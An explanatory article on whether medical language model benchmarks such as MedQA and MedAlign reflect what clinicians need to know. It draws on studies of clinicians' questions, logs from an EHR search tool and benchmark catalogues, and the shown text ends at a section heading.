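# Clinical benchmarks that miss what clinicians need to know, and the effect on measured progress in medical language models

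## What a clinical benchmark is and what it is said to miss

A clinical benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare computer models on medical tasks. Most of these models are now large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a question or instruction. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues note in *Medmarks* (2026) that clinicians already use them through both public chatbots such as ChatGPT and tools inside hospital record systems.

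A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset and a scoring rule. Medical papers most often use MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). Its task is to pick the best of four answers to a question. The English part of its dataset has 12,723 questions from real and practice papers for the United States medical licensing exam, and 1,273 of them serve as the test. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%, and the best system in 2020 scored 36.7%. When Warner and colleagues ran 61 models, many of them small, on MedQA, the average score was about 78%. They describe an older suite of such question sets as mostly saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the top that the tests barely distinguish between them.

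The scoring rule can change a model's result. Warner and colleagues noticed that their first grader marked correct choices wrong when they were written in an unexpected form, so they built one that accepts the option's letter, its text or both. Free-text answers are harder to score because there is no letter to match. Researchers need a reference answer, usually from a clinician, and a person or program to judge how well the model's answer agrees with it. Warner and colleagues used other language models as judges and found that some of the newer ones could correct poor reference answers.

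### An exam question and a request about a patient

One sample question in the MedQA paper describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. His temperature is normal, his urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. The correct answer is the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the other options are the autoimmune disease lupus and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and syphilis. The question includes all the relevant facts about the man, along with a few irrelevant ones, such as his mother's rheumatoid arthritis. The reader has to supply the medical knowledge, and Jin and colleagues print the textbook passage that contains it.

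MedAlign is a dataset of instructions that practising clinicians wrote for an imagined AI assistant. One of them is "Has she ever been on a statin before?" Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. The answer is in the patient's electronic health record (EHR), not in a textbook. An EHR is the hospital's stored record of a patient's notes, results, medications, orders and codes over time. Part of it is structured, meaning that it is stored in tables under standard codes. The rest, roughly 80% according to *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (Bardhan, Roberts and Wang, 2023), is unstructured and consists mainly of free-text notes.

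Finding an answer in a patient's record can mean searching a lot of text. In the 276 records that Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) collected for *MEDALIGN*, the median patient had 78 visits, 101 notes and about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The longest record had nearly 500,000 tokens. By comparison, the average English question in MedQA has about 117 tokens.

Three clinicians read the woman's record and each wrote a different reference answer. One listed four statins with her reaction to each, including nausea and vomiting, and added that she had had muscle inflammation. Another named two of the drugs and wrote that she had stopped them because of muscle pain and because they did not work. The third only named the same two drugs. All three answers are correct, but a doctor about to write a prescription would learn far more from the first than from the third. One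 language model's answer, that she had never taken a statin, contradicts her record.

### Two kinds of information need

An information need is something a clinician must find out or produce to care for a patient, whether or not anyone phrases it as a question. In the first example, the missing information is general medical knowledge that anyone can look up, while in the second it is a fact about one patient that is found only in that patient's record.

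Bardhan and colleagues treat questions about one patient's record as a separate problem for several reasons. Clinical notes differ from medical articles in vocabulary, grammar and structure, and are full of ambiguous abbreviations ("pt" can mean the patient or physical therapy). Privacy law in most countries limits who may see them. A system that answers a general question can compare many articles and give weight to the consensus, but a fact about one patient may appear in only one note, which may be wrong.

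Many requests need both kinds of information. One clinician wanted to know a patient's seven-day risk of stroke after a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The method for estimating that risk comes from the medical literature, but the patient's age, blood pressure and symptoms have to come from the record.

An exam question about a patient can resemble the second kind of need, but its writer has already done the searching, chosen which findings to include and made sure that one option is best. Fleming and colleagues make this objection to exam-style benchmarks, and say that nobody knows whether good performance on them carries over to complex clinical settings.

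### What it would mean for a benchmark to be valid

Psychologists have terms for this problem because they also try to measure things that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or depression. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to medical models. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Content validity is how fully the test items represent the range of the work in question. Criterion validity is how well test scores predict an outside measure, such as accuracy on real patients.

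Alaa and colleagues use the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s, as their running example. A 1982 check of its content against the nine diagnostic criteria for depression then in force found that it covered six well and two in part, but omitted agitation. To test its criterion validity, researchers have compared its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses. Alaa and colleagues propose testing MedQA in the same way, by matching its questions with the charts of similar real patients and seeing whether models that do well on the questions also do well on the charts. Licensing exams have had some checks of this sort, but on human candidates, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that an exam that is a good proxy for a doctor's readiness is also a good proxy for a model's.

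A test can have one kind of validity and lack another. A test made only of exam questions has poor content validity for hospital work, since none of its items requires searching a record. It might still have fair criterion validity if the models that know the most medicine are also the best at reading charts. Whether they are has to be tested, and can't be inferred from how little the exam questions look like clinical work.

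### The claim about burnout and patient health

Fleming and colleagues built MedAlign because they thought existing benchmarks had held the field back. They cite studies in which clinicians spent 49% of their day interacting with computers instead of patients, and ten hours a week on documentation, which they count among the causes of burnout. A language model that took over some of this work might help. But they wrote in 2023 that research on whether such models improve outcomes like burnout or patient health was inadequate, "mainly due to" the benchmark datasets. They said these datasets had one or more of three faults: they did not represent what clinicians truly need, they covered only one specialty or one part of the record, or they were too simple because their makers generated the questions from templates.

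The criticism contains two claims. The first is that benchmarks have the three faults, all of which are failures of content validity. Anyone can check this by reading the datasets and comparing them with what clinicians ask for. The second is that these faults are the main reason so few people have studied outcomes. This could be false even if benchmarks have all three faults, and checking it would require finding out why researchers chose the studies they ran.

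The preprint cites a separate source for each of the three faults, and the sources vary in how much they establish. For the point about true clinician needs, it cites a 2018 contest on finding adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by treatment with a drug. The contest was part of the National NLP Clinical Challenges (n2c2), a series in which teams run their software on the same clinical texts. According to the organisers' description, the teams had to find drug names, doses and durations in about 500 discharge summaries (the summary a hospital writes when a patient leaves) and then link drugs to the harm they had done. Four physician assistant students and three nurses had labelled the texts, which came from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care patients. The description contains no survey of clinicians and doesn't compare the task with what clinicians want to know. At most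 the contest is an example of the fault, and a debatable one, because doctors do need to know whether a drug has harmed their patient.

For narrowness, Fleming and colleagues cite *Learning to Ask Like a Physician* (2022), in which Lehman, Lialin and colleagues mainly make a different complaint. They argue that existing question sets about health records are artificial, and so miss what physicians realistically want to know. To collect more realistic questions, they had ten medical experts read discharge summaries as if taking over the patient's care and write down any question that came to mind. The paper is good support for the first fault, but Fleming and colleagues do not cite it there. It is more an example of narrowness than an argument about it, since all of its 2,029 questions arose from a single type of document.

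The citations on templates are the strongest of the three. One is to emrQA, a very large set of questions made by inserting drugs, tests and diseases into fixed sentences. The other is to a later analysis by Yue and colleagues, which, according to Bardhan and colleagues, found emrQA's questions so repetitive that a model trained on 5 to 20% of them did as well as one trained on the full set.

Other evidence suggests the observation was broadly fair. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested their models on public benchmarks made from medical exams, while 40% relied on hospital data. According to Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), a review in the medical journal *JAMA* found that only 5% of studies evaluating language models for health care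 had used EHR data. Most studies in both counts did not use such data. The counts cover different sets of papers, and highly cited work may well use hospital data more often than the rest.

The paper gives no citation for "mainly due to". The works it cites for the three faults are about making or analysing datasets, and they don't explain why trials on burnout were rare. The claim is plausible, since a hospital will want some sign that a model can read a chart before trying it on real patients, and if the available benchmarks give none, the trial may never start. But other explanations are at least as easy to think of. GPT-4, the strongest model that Fleming and colleagues tested, had been public for less than six months when they wrote, which is very little time to plan, run and publish a trial. They also report that hospitals restrict access to patient data and that a clinician can take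 more than 30 minutes to review a single record to answer a question about it. Both obstacles make good benchmarks scarce, and both would also slow down a study of outcomes. Poor benchmarks and missing outcome studies could therefore appear together without one causing the other.

### From a score to an outcome

A high benchmark score is only the first step in showing that a model is useful. The model must also perform well on the real task, with real records, and clinicians must use it. Their use must change either the work itself (less time spent typing, say) or a decision about care. Finally, that change must improve an outcome, such as burnout or the patient's health.

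The statin request shows how each step can fail. A model that scores well on a test of such questions may still miss the relevant note in another hospital's records, where doctors write differently. Even if it finds the note, the doctor may not open the tool, or may not trust the answer enough to act on it. A doctor who reads the answer may already know it from the patient. If the answer does lead the doctor to choose a different drug, the patient may not do better on it.

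Medical researchers developed this kind of reasoning long before language models. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) arranged the evidence for X-rays and other scans in levels. The first three are the technical quality of the image, the accuracy of the diagnosis, and whether the result changes what the referring physician thinks. Higher levels cover effects on treatment and on the patient's health. Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. In *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*, Coiera describes a similar chain for health information systems, from a person's interaction with the system to the real-world outcome, and assesses benefits and costs separately at each stage.

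Criterion validity concerns only the first step, the inference from a benchmark score to performance on real tasks. A better benchmark can make that inference more reliable and save a hospital from testing a model that could not handle its records. The later steps depend on staff, software and how a clinic runs, which researchers have to observe directly. They can do this without waiting for a better benchmark. For example, a hospital can give a tool to only half of its doctors and compare burnout between the two groups.

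## What clinicians ask for

A benchmark can represent clinical work only if its makers know what clinicians have to find out while doing it. Researchers have studied this since at least the 1980s, first by standing in clinics and writing down the questions doctors had between patients, and more recently by reading the requests clinicians type into language models. The two methods give quite different pictures of the work, largely because each leaves out things the other counts.

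### Questions between patients

Smith (1996), in *What clinical information do doctors need?*, reviewed 13 studies of doctors' information needs. The most widely quoted, according to Smith, was by David Covell and colleagues, who spent half a day with each of 47 internal medicine physicians in Los Angeles county. On a questionnaire, the physicians said they needed information roughly once a week, but when interviewed after each patient, they raised 269 questions in 409 visits, or nearly six per physician in half a day. They believed they relied heavily on print for answers, but most often they asked another doctor. Smith notes that the interviewers may have prompted some questions that would not otherwise have come up, but the gap between the questionnaire and the interviews is still large enough to cast doubt on any list of needs that clinicians compile from memory.

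*Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 1999) followed 103 family doctors in eastern Iowa for two half days each. A researcher stood in the hallway and recorded every question, including the "vague, fleeting uncertainties" that doctors normally keep to themselves. The doctors asked 1,101 questions, looked for answers to 399 of them straight away, and found answers to 318. They spent less than two minutes looking on average, and only two questions led to a formal search of the medical literature.

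In Oregon, Paul Gorman and colleagues interviewed 49 primary care doctors after each patient. Guilherme Del Fiol and colleagues later pooled 11 such studies, covering 7,012 questions, in *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014). The table's last column gives answered questions as a share of all questions, including those nobody pursued.

| Study | Questions per patient | Pursued | Answered |
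|---|---|---|---|
| Covell, Los Angeles | 0.66 | – | about a third |
| Gorman, Oregon | 0.57 | under a third | under a quarter |
| Ely and colleagues, Iowa | 0.32 | 36% | 29% |
| Del Fiol, 11 studies pooled | 0.57 | 51% | about 40% |

At the pooled rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients in a day has about eleven questions and leaves about seven of them unanswered. The pooled figures are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the share of questions that doctors pursue. Individual studies vary far more, and Ely and colleagues cite earlier counts ranging from 0.7 questions per ten patients in a private office to 57.7 per ten on a hospital teaching service.

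In Del Fiol's review, the main barriers to pursuing a question were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed. Gorman's team tested twelve factors that might lead a doctor to pursue a question, and only two predicted it: the urgency of the patient's problem and the doctor's belief that a definitive answer existed. In Iowa, doctors most often let a question go because, after voicing the doubt, they felt able to make a reasonable decision anyway. But when the Oregon researchers gave 60 of the questions to medical librarians, the librarians answered most of them, and the doctors thought the information would have affected the patient in 40% of cases. The librarians took an average of 43 minutes per question, more time than doctors have between appointments.

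Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (2000), in *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions*, combined the Iowa and Oregon questions and sorted all 1,396 into 64 types. The most common types were questions about the drug of choice for a condition (11%), the cause of a symptom (8%) and the right test for a situation (8%). In the original Iowa analysis, "What is the dose of drug X?" was also among the three most common types. Many real questions therefore fit a fixed sentence pattern with a slot for the drug or disease, so a benchmark question that could have been made from a template can still be realistic.

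The taxonomy paper also contains a warning about all such counts. The Iowa doctors asked about the causes of symptoms more often than the Oregon doctors did. But the Oregon doctors were asked to report questions about "diagnosis or management", while the Iowa doctors were asked to report anything they were unsure of, so the wording of the request may explain part of the difference.

### Facts in the patient's own record

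In the Iowa study, Ely and colleagues wanted to help the publishers of textbooks and databases, so they did not count questions about facts that the doctor could get from the patient or the medical record, such as "What was her blood potassium concentration?" Del Fiol's review also focused on general medical knowledge, according to Physician's Weekly.

Researchers in other countries have built on the same work. *Role of professional networks on social media in addressing clinical questions*, a study of a Facebook group for general practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, repeats the Iowa definition and its exclusion. *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?* used the Iowa and Oregon taxonomy to sort questions that primary care doctors in Rio de Janeiro sent to heart specialists. *Clinical questions in primary care* (Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues, 2022)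 collected 238 questions from 31 doctors at two practices to see how many could be answered using online evidence resources. All three studies concern the kind of question that a reference work or a colleague can settle.

*Physicians' information needs* (1991) did count questions about the record. Jerome Osheroff and colleagues had an anthropologist, Diana Forsythe, observe 24 physicians and medical students on the general medicine service of a university hospital in Pittsburgh. In the 17 hours of ward rounds, meetings and clinic sessions that the paper covers, the group discussed about 90 patients and raised an average of five clinical questions about each. Of the 337 questions that arose from patient care, 52% were about facts that the medical record could have contained. Another 23% were questions that a library, textbook, journal or literature database might answer. The rest required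 combining the patient's details with medical knowledge. Smith gives an example: "Why do you think this patient has had three deep vein thromboses?"

Roughly three quarters of the questions needed the patient's record, either alone or together with medical knowledge. The exact share would not hold elsewhere, because the questions came from one small group in a teaching hospital, where senior doctors question juniors partly to teach them. A family doctor who has known a patient for years will need to look up less. Still, a count that excludes questions about the record can miss much of what clinicians ask. Exam-style benchmarks agree fairly well with the office studies about what doctors want to know, partly because both leave out the record.

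### Requests to a tool that reads the record

Hospitals can now log what clinicians ask of software that searches patient records. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of Scout, a language-model tool that Duke University's health system built and runs inside its record software. A clinician opens one patient's chart and types an instruction. Scout then searches the notes, results and medications and writes an answer with a citation for each claim. Half of its responses took less than 40 seconds. When the Iowa doctors looked for an answer, they spent a median of 60 seconds.

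Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks, using 46,485 distinct prompts. Yeh and colleagues labelled each task by what the user wanted done. Summarising or synthesising made up 40.4% of the tasks. Retrieving one or a few facts accounted for 15.9%, drafting or rewriting a document for 15.7%, and evaluating or deriving something, such as a risk score, for 14.7%. Another 10.9% were structured extraction, in which Scout fills in a form or table with set fields. The rest were unclear.

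The requests range from a few words to a page of instructions. One clinician asked, "Why is this patient having surgery today?" Another wanted a brief account of a patient's sleep history and the reason for referral to the sleep clinic. A cardiologist handing over to a colleague wanted a few sentences on each patient for an email. Few of these requests have a single correct answer.

Retrieval was part of more tasks than the 15.9% labeled as retrieval, because each task received only one label. When a prompt asked for several things, the label described the final product. A request for a discharge summary counted as drafting even if Scout first had to find the test results, medications and follow-up appointments. Retrieval had the lowest priority, so the category contains only requests that asked for nothing more than a fact. A model that could not find facts in a chart would fail at most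 of the other tasks too.

The percentages also count tasks rather than people, so they are a fair measure of the tool's workload but a poor guide to how many clinicians have a given need. The most intensive fifth of users, ranked by tasks per active day, produced 59% of all tasks. Nearly half of the tasks came from prompts that users had saved for reuse or had applied unchanged to more than one patient. If a resident runs one extraction prompt on fifty charts, that counts as fifty tasks.

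### Differences between roles

Attending physicians (the senior doctors responsible for a patient's care) asked for summaries most often, at 50.6% of their tasks. Residents and fellows, who are still in training, had the largest shares of structured extraction (20.2%) and of work for research or patient registries (6.2%). Physician assistants, nurse practitioners and other advanced practice providers had the largest share of drafting (21.5%) and used saved prompts for about a third of their tasks.

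Registered nurses had the most distinctive mix of tasks. Evaluation made up 43.4% of their tasks, about three times its share overall. Quality and safety work also made up a larger share of their requests than of any other group's. Most of these requests were for an evaluation, such as determining exactly when a patient met the official criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But they were only 8.5% of nurses' requests, so they can explain only a small part of the difference. The way nurses got access may explain more. Duke opened Scout to physicians and advanced practice providers across the health system in July 2026, but not to registered nurses. The 148 nurses in the logs had joined earlier, through a trial or a limited launch, and Yeh and colleagues caution that they may not represent nurses in general. In a group of that size, a few people with a repetitive screening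 job could shift the distribution.

Clinicians' roles were modestly associated with the types of request they made (Cramér's V was between 0.15 and 0.18, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one). A single benchmark for "clinicians" could therefore still be useful, but if half of its items were requests for summaries, its results would be more informative for an attending physician than for a nurse.

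### Questions to models that can't see the record

MedArena is a website where clinicians put a question to two unnamed language models and choose the answer they prefer. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 of these preferences, collected from 357 clinicians between March and November 2025. Most of those who stated a qualification were doctors, and 62% of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience. The models cannot open a patient's chart, and the site asks users not to enter details that could identify a patient.

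In about a third of the queries, clinicians asked for medical knowledge or evidence, such as whether surgeons routinely place stents inside the skull to treat stroke. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth concerned cases and diagnosis. The small remainder covered patient communication, documentation and everything else. In about 20% of the conversations, the clinician replied to the models at least once before choosing between them.

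Wu and colleagues conclude that only the first third resembles the factual recall that MedQA and similar benchmarks test, and that these benchmarks cover the rest poorly. This probably overstates the mismatch. One query in the diagnosis group describes an otherwise healthy 50-year-old with a first seizure and unremarkable blood tests, and asks for the next appropriate step in the workup. Apart from the missing answer options, it could be an exam question. If most queries in that group are like this one, about half of what clinicians asked on MedArena is close to exam material in content. MedArena differs from an exam more in form, because the answers are free text and the clinician can ask a follow-up question.

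Some users may also have been testing the models instead of seeking help. The site exists to compare models, and its users submitted fewer than five preferences each on average, compared with about 30 tasks per user on Scout. One user asked for 15 ways a physician could use a language model. A doctor comparing models has good reason to ask questions they can already answer, and textbook cases are convenient for that. The published figures can't be used to separate these tests from real requests for help.

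Users could also explain their choices, and did so for 153 of the 1,571 preferences. About a third of these comments praised depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and about a tenth mentioned references or up-to-date guidelines. According to the paper's abstract, clinicians also cited clarity of presentation more often than accuracy, but accuracy ranks second in its results. The reasons varied with the task. Presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons for queries about communicating with patients, but with so few comments overall, that figure must come from a small number of people.

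The comments suggest that correct answers differ in how useful they are, which a score for choosing the right option cannot measure. They do not show that clinicians care more about detail than about accuracy. When both answers are correct, clinicians have to choose between them on other grounds. Clinicians who asked because they did not know the answer may also be unable to tell which response is wrong, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive errors could win votes.

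### Why the request mixes differ

A request mix is the share of each kind of task among clinicians' requests to a system. The table compares the mixes from Scout and MedArena with questions from the two older sources that sorted them in a similar way.

| Source | Who or what received the question | Mix | What the method leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physicians' information needs* | Colleagues on a teaching service | Fact in the record 52%; medical literature 23%; both combined 26% | Needs that nobody expressed |
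| *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* | Mostly an interviewer or observer | Drug treatment 34%; cause of a symptom or finding 24% | Facts about the patient |
| Wu and colleagues | Two language models without a chart | Knowledge and evidence about 33%; treatment and guidelines about 33%; cases and diagnosis about 20% | The patient's record and identity |
| Yeh and colleagues | A language model with one patient's chart | Summary 40.4%; retrieval 15.9%; drafting 15.7%; evaluation 14.7%; extraction 10.9% | Questions not tied to one patient; follow-up questions |

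The most obvious reason for the differences is access to the patient's record. Nobody asks MedArena to summarise an admission, because the models have nothing to summarise unless the user types it in. A clinician asking about a particular patient must condense the case first. One user asked how to treat haemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a dangerous overreaction of the immune system, in a 35-year-old whose tests for cancer, infection, autoimmune disease and genetic causes had all been negative. Someone had already read that patient's results and reduced them to a line, as the writer of an exam question does for the candidate.

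A tool's stated purpose also affects what people ask of it. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so the treatment questions that make up a third of MedArena fall outside its purpose. Some users went beyond this limit. One asked Scout to determine a patient's triage level in the emergency department, and another asked for an overnight assessment and plan for a patient in intensive care. Still, the low number of treatment questions in the Scout logs is a poor measure of how often Duke's doctors wonder which drug to give, because they may take those questions elsewhere.

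The two studies also use different categories, so subtracting one study's percentages from the other's would be meaningless. Yeh and colleagues sorted requests by operation, while Wu and colleagues sorted them mostly by topic. A MedArena query about which oral antibiotics to prescribe at discharge falls under treatment, but in the Scout scheme it would probably be an evaluation, because that category includes recommendations.

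Language models assigned the labels in both newer studies. The MedArena team used GPT-4o mini, and the Duke team used GPT-5.6 Luna with categories that a physician had developed on 500 prompts. The physician then reviewed a separate sample, but this was not a formal test of accuracy, so the error rate is unknown. People find this kind of sorting difficult too. When 11 people applied the taxonomy of 64 question types to the same 100 questions, they agreed only 55% of the time, although they did better with its five broadest headings. Small differences between categories, such as the one between retrieval and drafting at Duke, are therefore not worth interpreting. The large lead for summaries is much less likely to be an artefact, though the line between a summary and a drafted note depends on the coding rules. Those rules also inflate the share of tasks for direct patient care, which Yeh and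 colleagues put at 92.5%, because most requests about a patient went into that group unless the prompt stated another purpose.

### Requests and needs

Ely and colleagues distinguish "user based" questions, which researchers collect regardless of how anyone might answer them, from "system based" questions, which people submit to a particular computer system. Scout's logs and MedArena's queries are both system based. They record what clinicians thought the tool could help with, in words they thought it could process. A doctor who wonders "What is causing her abdominal pain?" has to turn that into a question about what causes such pain in girls her age before a reference work can help.

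Scout's logs show how a tool can change what its users request. In May 2026, users set it to search a patient's entire history in 31.7% of tasks. These searches cost a median of $1.51 each, compared with $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days, and Duke phased out the one-click option in favour of a two-year window. By July the share had fallen to zero, although users could still search further back by entering dates by hand. It is unlikely that the need for full histories had disappeared in those two months.

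The logs also leave out clinicians who never opened the tool. Access to Scout required a short training course, and four weeks after the July launch, users of about a third of the 8,306 eligible accounts had completed it. The rest may have different information needs. Observation can show clinicians' needs more directly than logs can. In *Clinical Information Needs in Context*, Currie, Graham and colleagues watched physicians and nurses think aloud as they used a clinical information system, and noted how the clinicians tried to meet each need and whether they succeeded.

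After 35 hours of observation in the Pittsburgh study, Forsythe and her colleagues reported that many needs did not take the form of a grammatical question and that some were never put into words. Other needs were expressed as questions that meant something different from what they appeared to ask. One doctor said, "What do you do for the treatment of breast cancer?" Her patient had exhausted every known treatment, and she was asking how a doctor copes with having nothing left to offer. A model that took her question literally would have replied with a list of drugs, which was not what she needed.

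The same research group sorted clinicians' needs into recognised, already satisfied and unrecognised. Unrecognised needs are the hardest to study because the people who have them can't report them. A survey for the Massachusetts Medical Society in the 1980s looked for them by testing doctors on facts that expert panels thought they should know. According to Smith, more than a third did not know that glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months, is a good measure of diabetic control. Half did not know that elderly patients with uncomplicated heart failure should stop taking the drug digoxin. Finding unrecognised needs requires someone else to judge what clinicians should know, and that judgement can be wrong. Later papers disputed the advice on digoxin, so some of the doctors who failed that item may have needed no correction.

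Clinicians can overlook facts in a chart in the same way, and in a survey some Scout users reported that it had found information they had missed. A benchmark made from real requests will rarely test whether a model can find such facts, because each item starts with something a clinician thought to ask. It can do so only where a reference answer goes beyond the question. In the statin example from MedAlign, one clinician's answer did this by mentioning the patient's muscle inflammation.

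## Exam questions, narrow tasks and single specialties

In late 2020, Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues in Vienna and Oxford began cataloguing the datasets that others had used to develop and test software on medical text. For *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals* (2022), they searched the medical literature and a preprint server, added datasets from the websites of research contests, and found 450 in total. They counted a dataset as a benchmark if it had a stated scoring method and other researchers could get it by download, registration or request. Only 205 met both conditions.

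Two doctors on the team judged how each dataset related to patient care and considered 135 of the benchmarks clinically relevant. Of these, 117 tested only a technical step, such as recognising disease names in a sentence. A useful tool may depend on such steps, but doctors do not need them done for their own sake. The other 18 benchmarks (13.3%) matched a real clinical task directly.

Eleven of the 18 required a system to answer questions about medical images such as scans or tissue samples, label them or draft reports on them. Five more were for searching the medical literature, and one was for helping patients look up what they had read in their clinical reports. Only emrQA, the large set of questions made from templates, required a system to find answers in a patient's notes. The answer to one of its questions, "Why did the patient need lantus?" (a brand of insulin), is a pair of high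 blood sugar readings. Blagec and colleagues also informally checked the quality of the 18 and found repeated items and some that did not resemble clinical work, such as "What is not pictured in this image?"

### The work clinicians wanted to hand over

Blagec and colleagues used an earlier study to check whether the benchmarks covered what clinicians wanted help with. In *Towards better healthcare*, Frühwirt and Duckworth (2019) had trained statistical models on thousands of ratings to estimate which health care activities machines could take over and which they should. The activities came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do.

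Blagec and colleagues kept the activities that doctors commonly perform and that language software might assist. They matched a benchmark to an activity if the benchmark's task was directly relevant to that activity. For example, they matched answering questions about images to processing X-rays, and literature search to keeping up with professional reading. The table lists, in order, the 15 activities that clinicians most wanted to automate, with the number of benchmarks for each.

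| Work activity | Directly relevant | Indirectly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Write reports or evaluations | 3 | 0 |
| Enter patient or treatment data into computers | 0 | 0 |
| Develop treatment plans | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare official health documents or records | 0 | 0 |
| Verify accuracy of patient information | 0 | 0 |
| Schedule procedures or appointments | 0 | 0 |
| Process billing information | 0 | 3 |
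| Inform other professionals about a patient's condition and care | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare scientific or technical reports | 0 | 0 |
| Verify that medical activities meet standards | 0 | 0 |
| Review professional literature | 4 | 9 |
| Order supplies or equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Process paperwork | 0 | 0 |
| Gather information from patient histories | 1 | 9 |
| Process X-rays or other images | 9 | 24 |

Eleven of the 15 activities had no directly relevant benchmark, and ten of those had no indirectly relevant one either. Image processing had by far the most benchmarks but came last on the list. Report writing came first and had three, probably the three sets for drafting radiology and pathology reports. A researcher comparing systems for writing referral letters or discharge summaries would have found no benchmark. The activity closest to summarising a patient for a colleague also had none, although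 summaries later became the most common request to Duke's record-search tool.

The exact count of eleven depends on how Blagec and colleagues matched benchmarks to activities. Three of the 18 benchmarks come from a yearly contest in which systems search for articles to support decisions about diagnosis, tests and treatment. Someone else might have matched these to developing treatment plans, which would have reduced the count to ten. The list of activities also reflects what clinicians would like to hand over, which is not quite the same as what they need to find out, since it includes chores such as ordering supplies.

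A zero in the table means that no public benchmark existed, though researchers may still have worked on the problem. Outside researchers could get only about half of the 450 datasets, and Blagec and colleagues say that much clinical research uses hospital data that never leaves the institution. Their reasons for the gaps include privacy law, the cost of building benchmarks, and researchers' preference for problems that bear directly on treatment. The catalogue covers language tasks, so it leaves out software that only classifies images or guides surgery. It is good evidence that public benchmarks neglected paperwork in 2020, but it can't show what they cover now.

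### The shift to exam questions

None of the 18 directly relevant benchmarks in the catalogue used licensing exam questions, but within a few years such questions had become the usual way to test a medical language model. In the count by Alaa and colleagues, 60% of the most cited papers used public benchmarks based on them.

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. At least 14 of the 39 took some or all of their questions from exams, including licensing exams in Spain, China, South Korea and Sweden. Two of the 14 benchmarks were altered versions of MedQA. The distinction between knowledge and practice is loose, since the review's table lists the Swedish exam questions under practice.

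Exams are less dominant among medical studies as a whole. The largest count, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), covers 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. About 37% used exam-style tasks, 40% used simulated scenarios, and 23% used data from real patients. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) found almost the same share of exam studies in *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, which covered 142 articles from the first nine months of 2023. In most of the remaining articles, medical professionals judged the model's answers, usually to no more than 50 questions.

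The 23% of studies that used real patient data is much higher than the 5% in the earlier *JAMA* review. Some of the increase may be genuine, because Chen and colleagues included more recent work. But the two reviews used different searches and categories, so the figures do not measure a trend. By September 2025, 1,048 studies had tested models on real patient data. The shortage of good public benchmarks had evidently not stopped researchers from using such data, though most of these studies did not measure burnout or patients' health.

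Studies of newer systems have much the same emphasis. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reviews 157 studies of systems that look up documents before they answer. Clinical question answering appears in 57% of those studies, and writing summaries or reports in only 15%.

### How an exam question works

Exam questions are easy to score because a program can mark the answers without a clinician. But their design limits what a correct answer can show. The vignette, or short description of the patient, supplies information that a doctor in a clinic would have to think to collect, such as the sexual history and urine test results in the MedQA question about the man with pain on urination. The four options also make the choice easier by leaving out gonorrhoea, which can cause the same symptoms and which a doctor would normally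 test for. A model can therefore get the question right without being able to tell the two infections apart.

Exam questions seldom accept "insufficient information" as an answer. Gong and colleagues report that only three of 18 knowledge benchmarks had any questions that did. In clinical practice this is often the right response, and a model that always gives a diagnosis could do harm. A benchmark that never gives credit for requesting more tests cannot distinguish such a model from a more cautious one.

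Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with notes from a large academic hospital and found that it had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The notes contained far more medical concepts than the vignettes, many of which were irrelevant to the decision at hand. They also found that a correct answer on MedQA poorly predicted how a model would do on similar real patients.

The need for one best answer also limits exams to matters on which the profession largely agrees. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* points out that clinical evidence is often missing or contradictory, for instance when trials and observational studies disagree, and that exam questions typically lag several years behind the evidence. A model could do very well on settled questions and still be overconfident about unsettled ones.

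Some newer tests give the model less of the patient's story at the start. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes one that uses 200 scenarios from published teaching cases. Each scenario has separate materials for the doctor and the patient. The model under test receives only the doctor's materials and has to work out what to ask a second model, which plays the patient. But the cases were still written for teaching, and the model does not have to search years of notes.

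### Which specialties the tests cover

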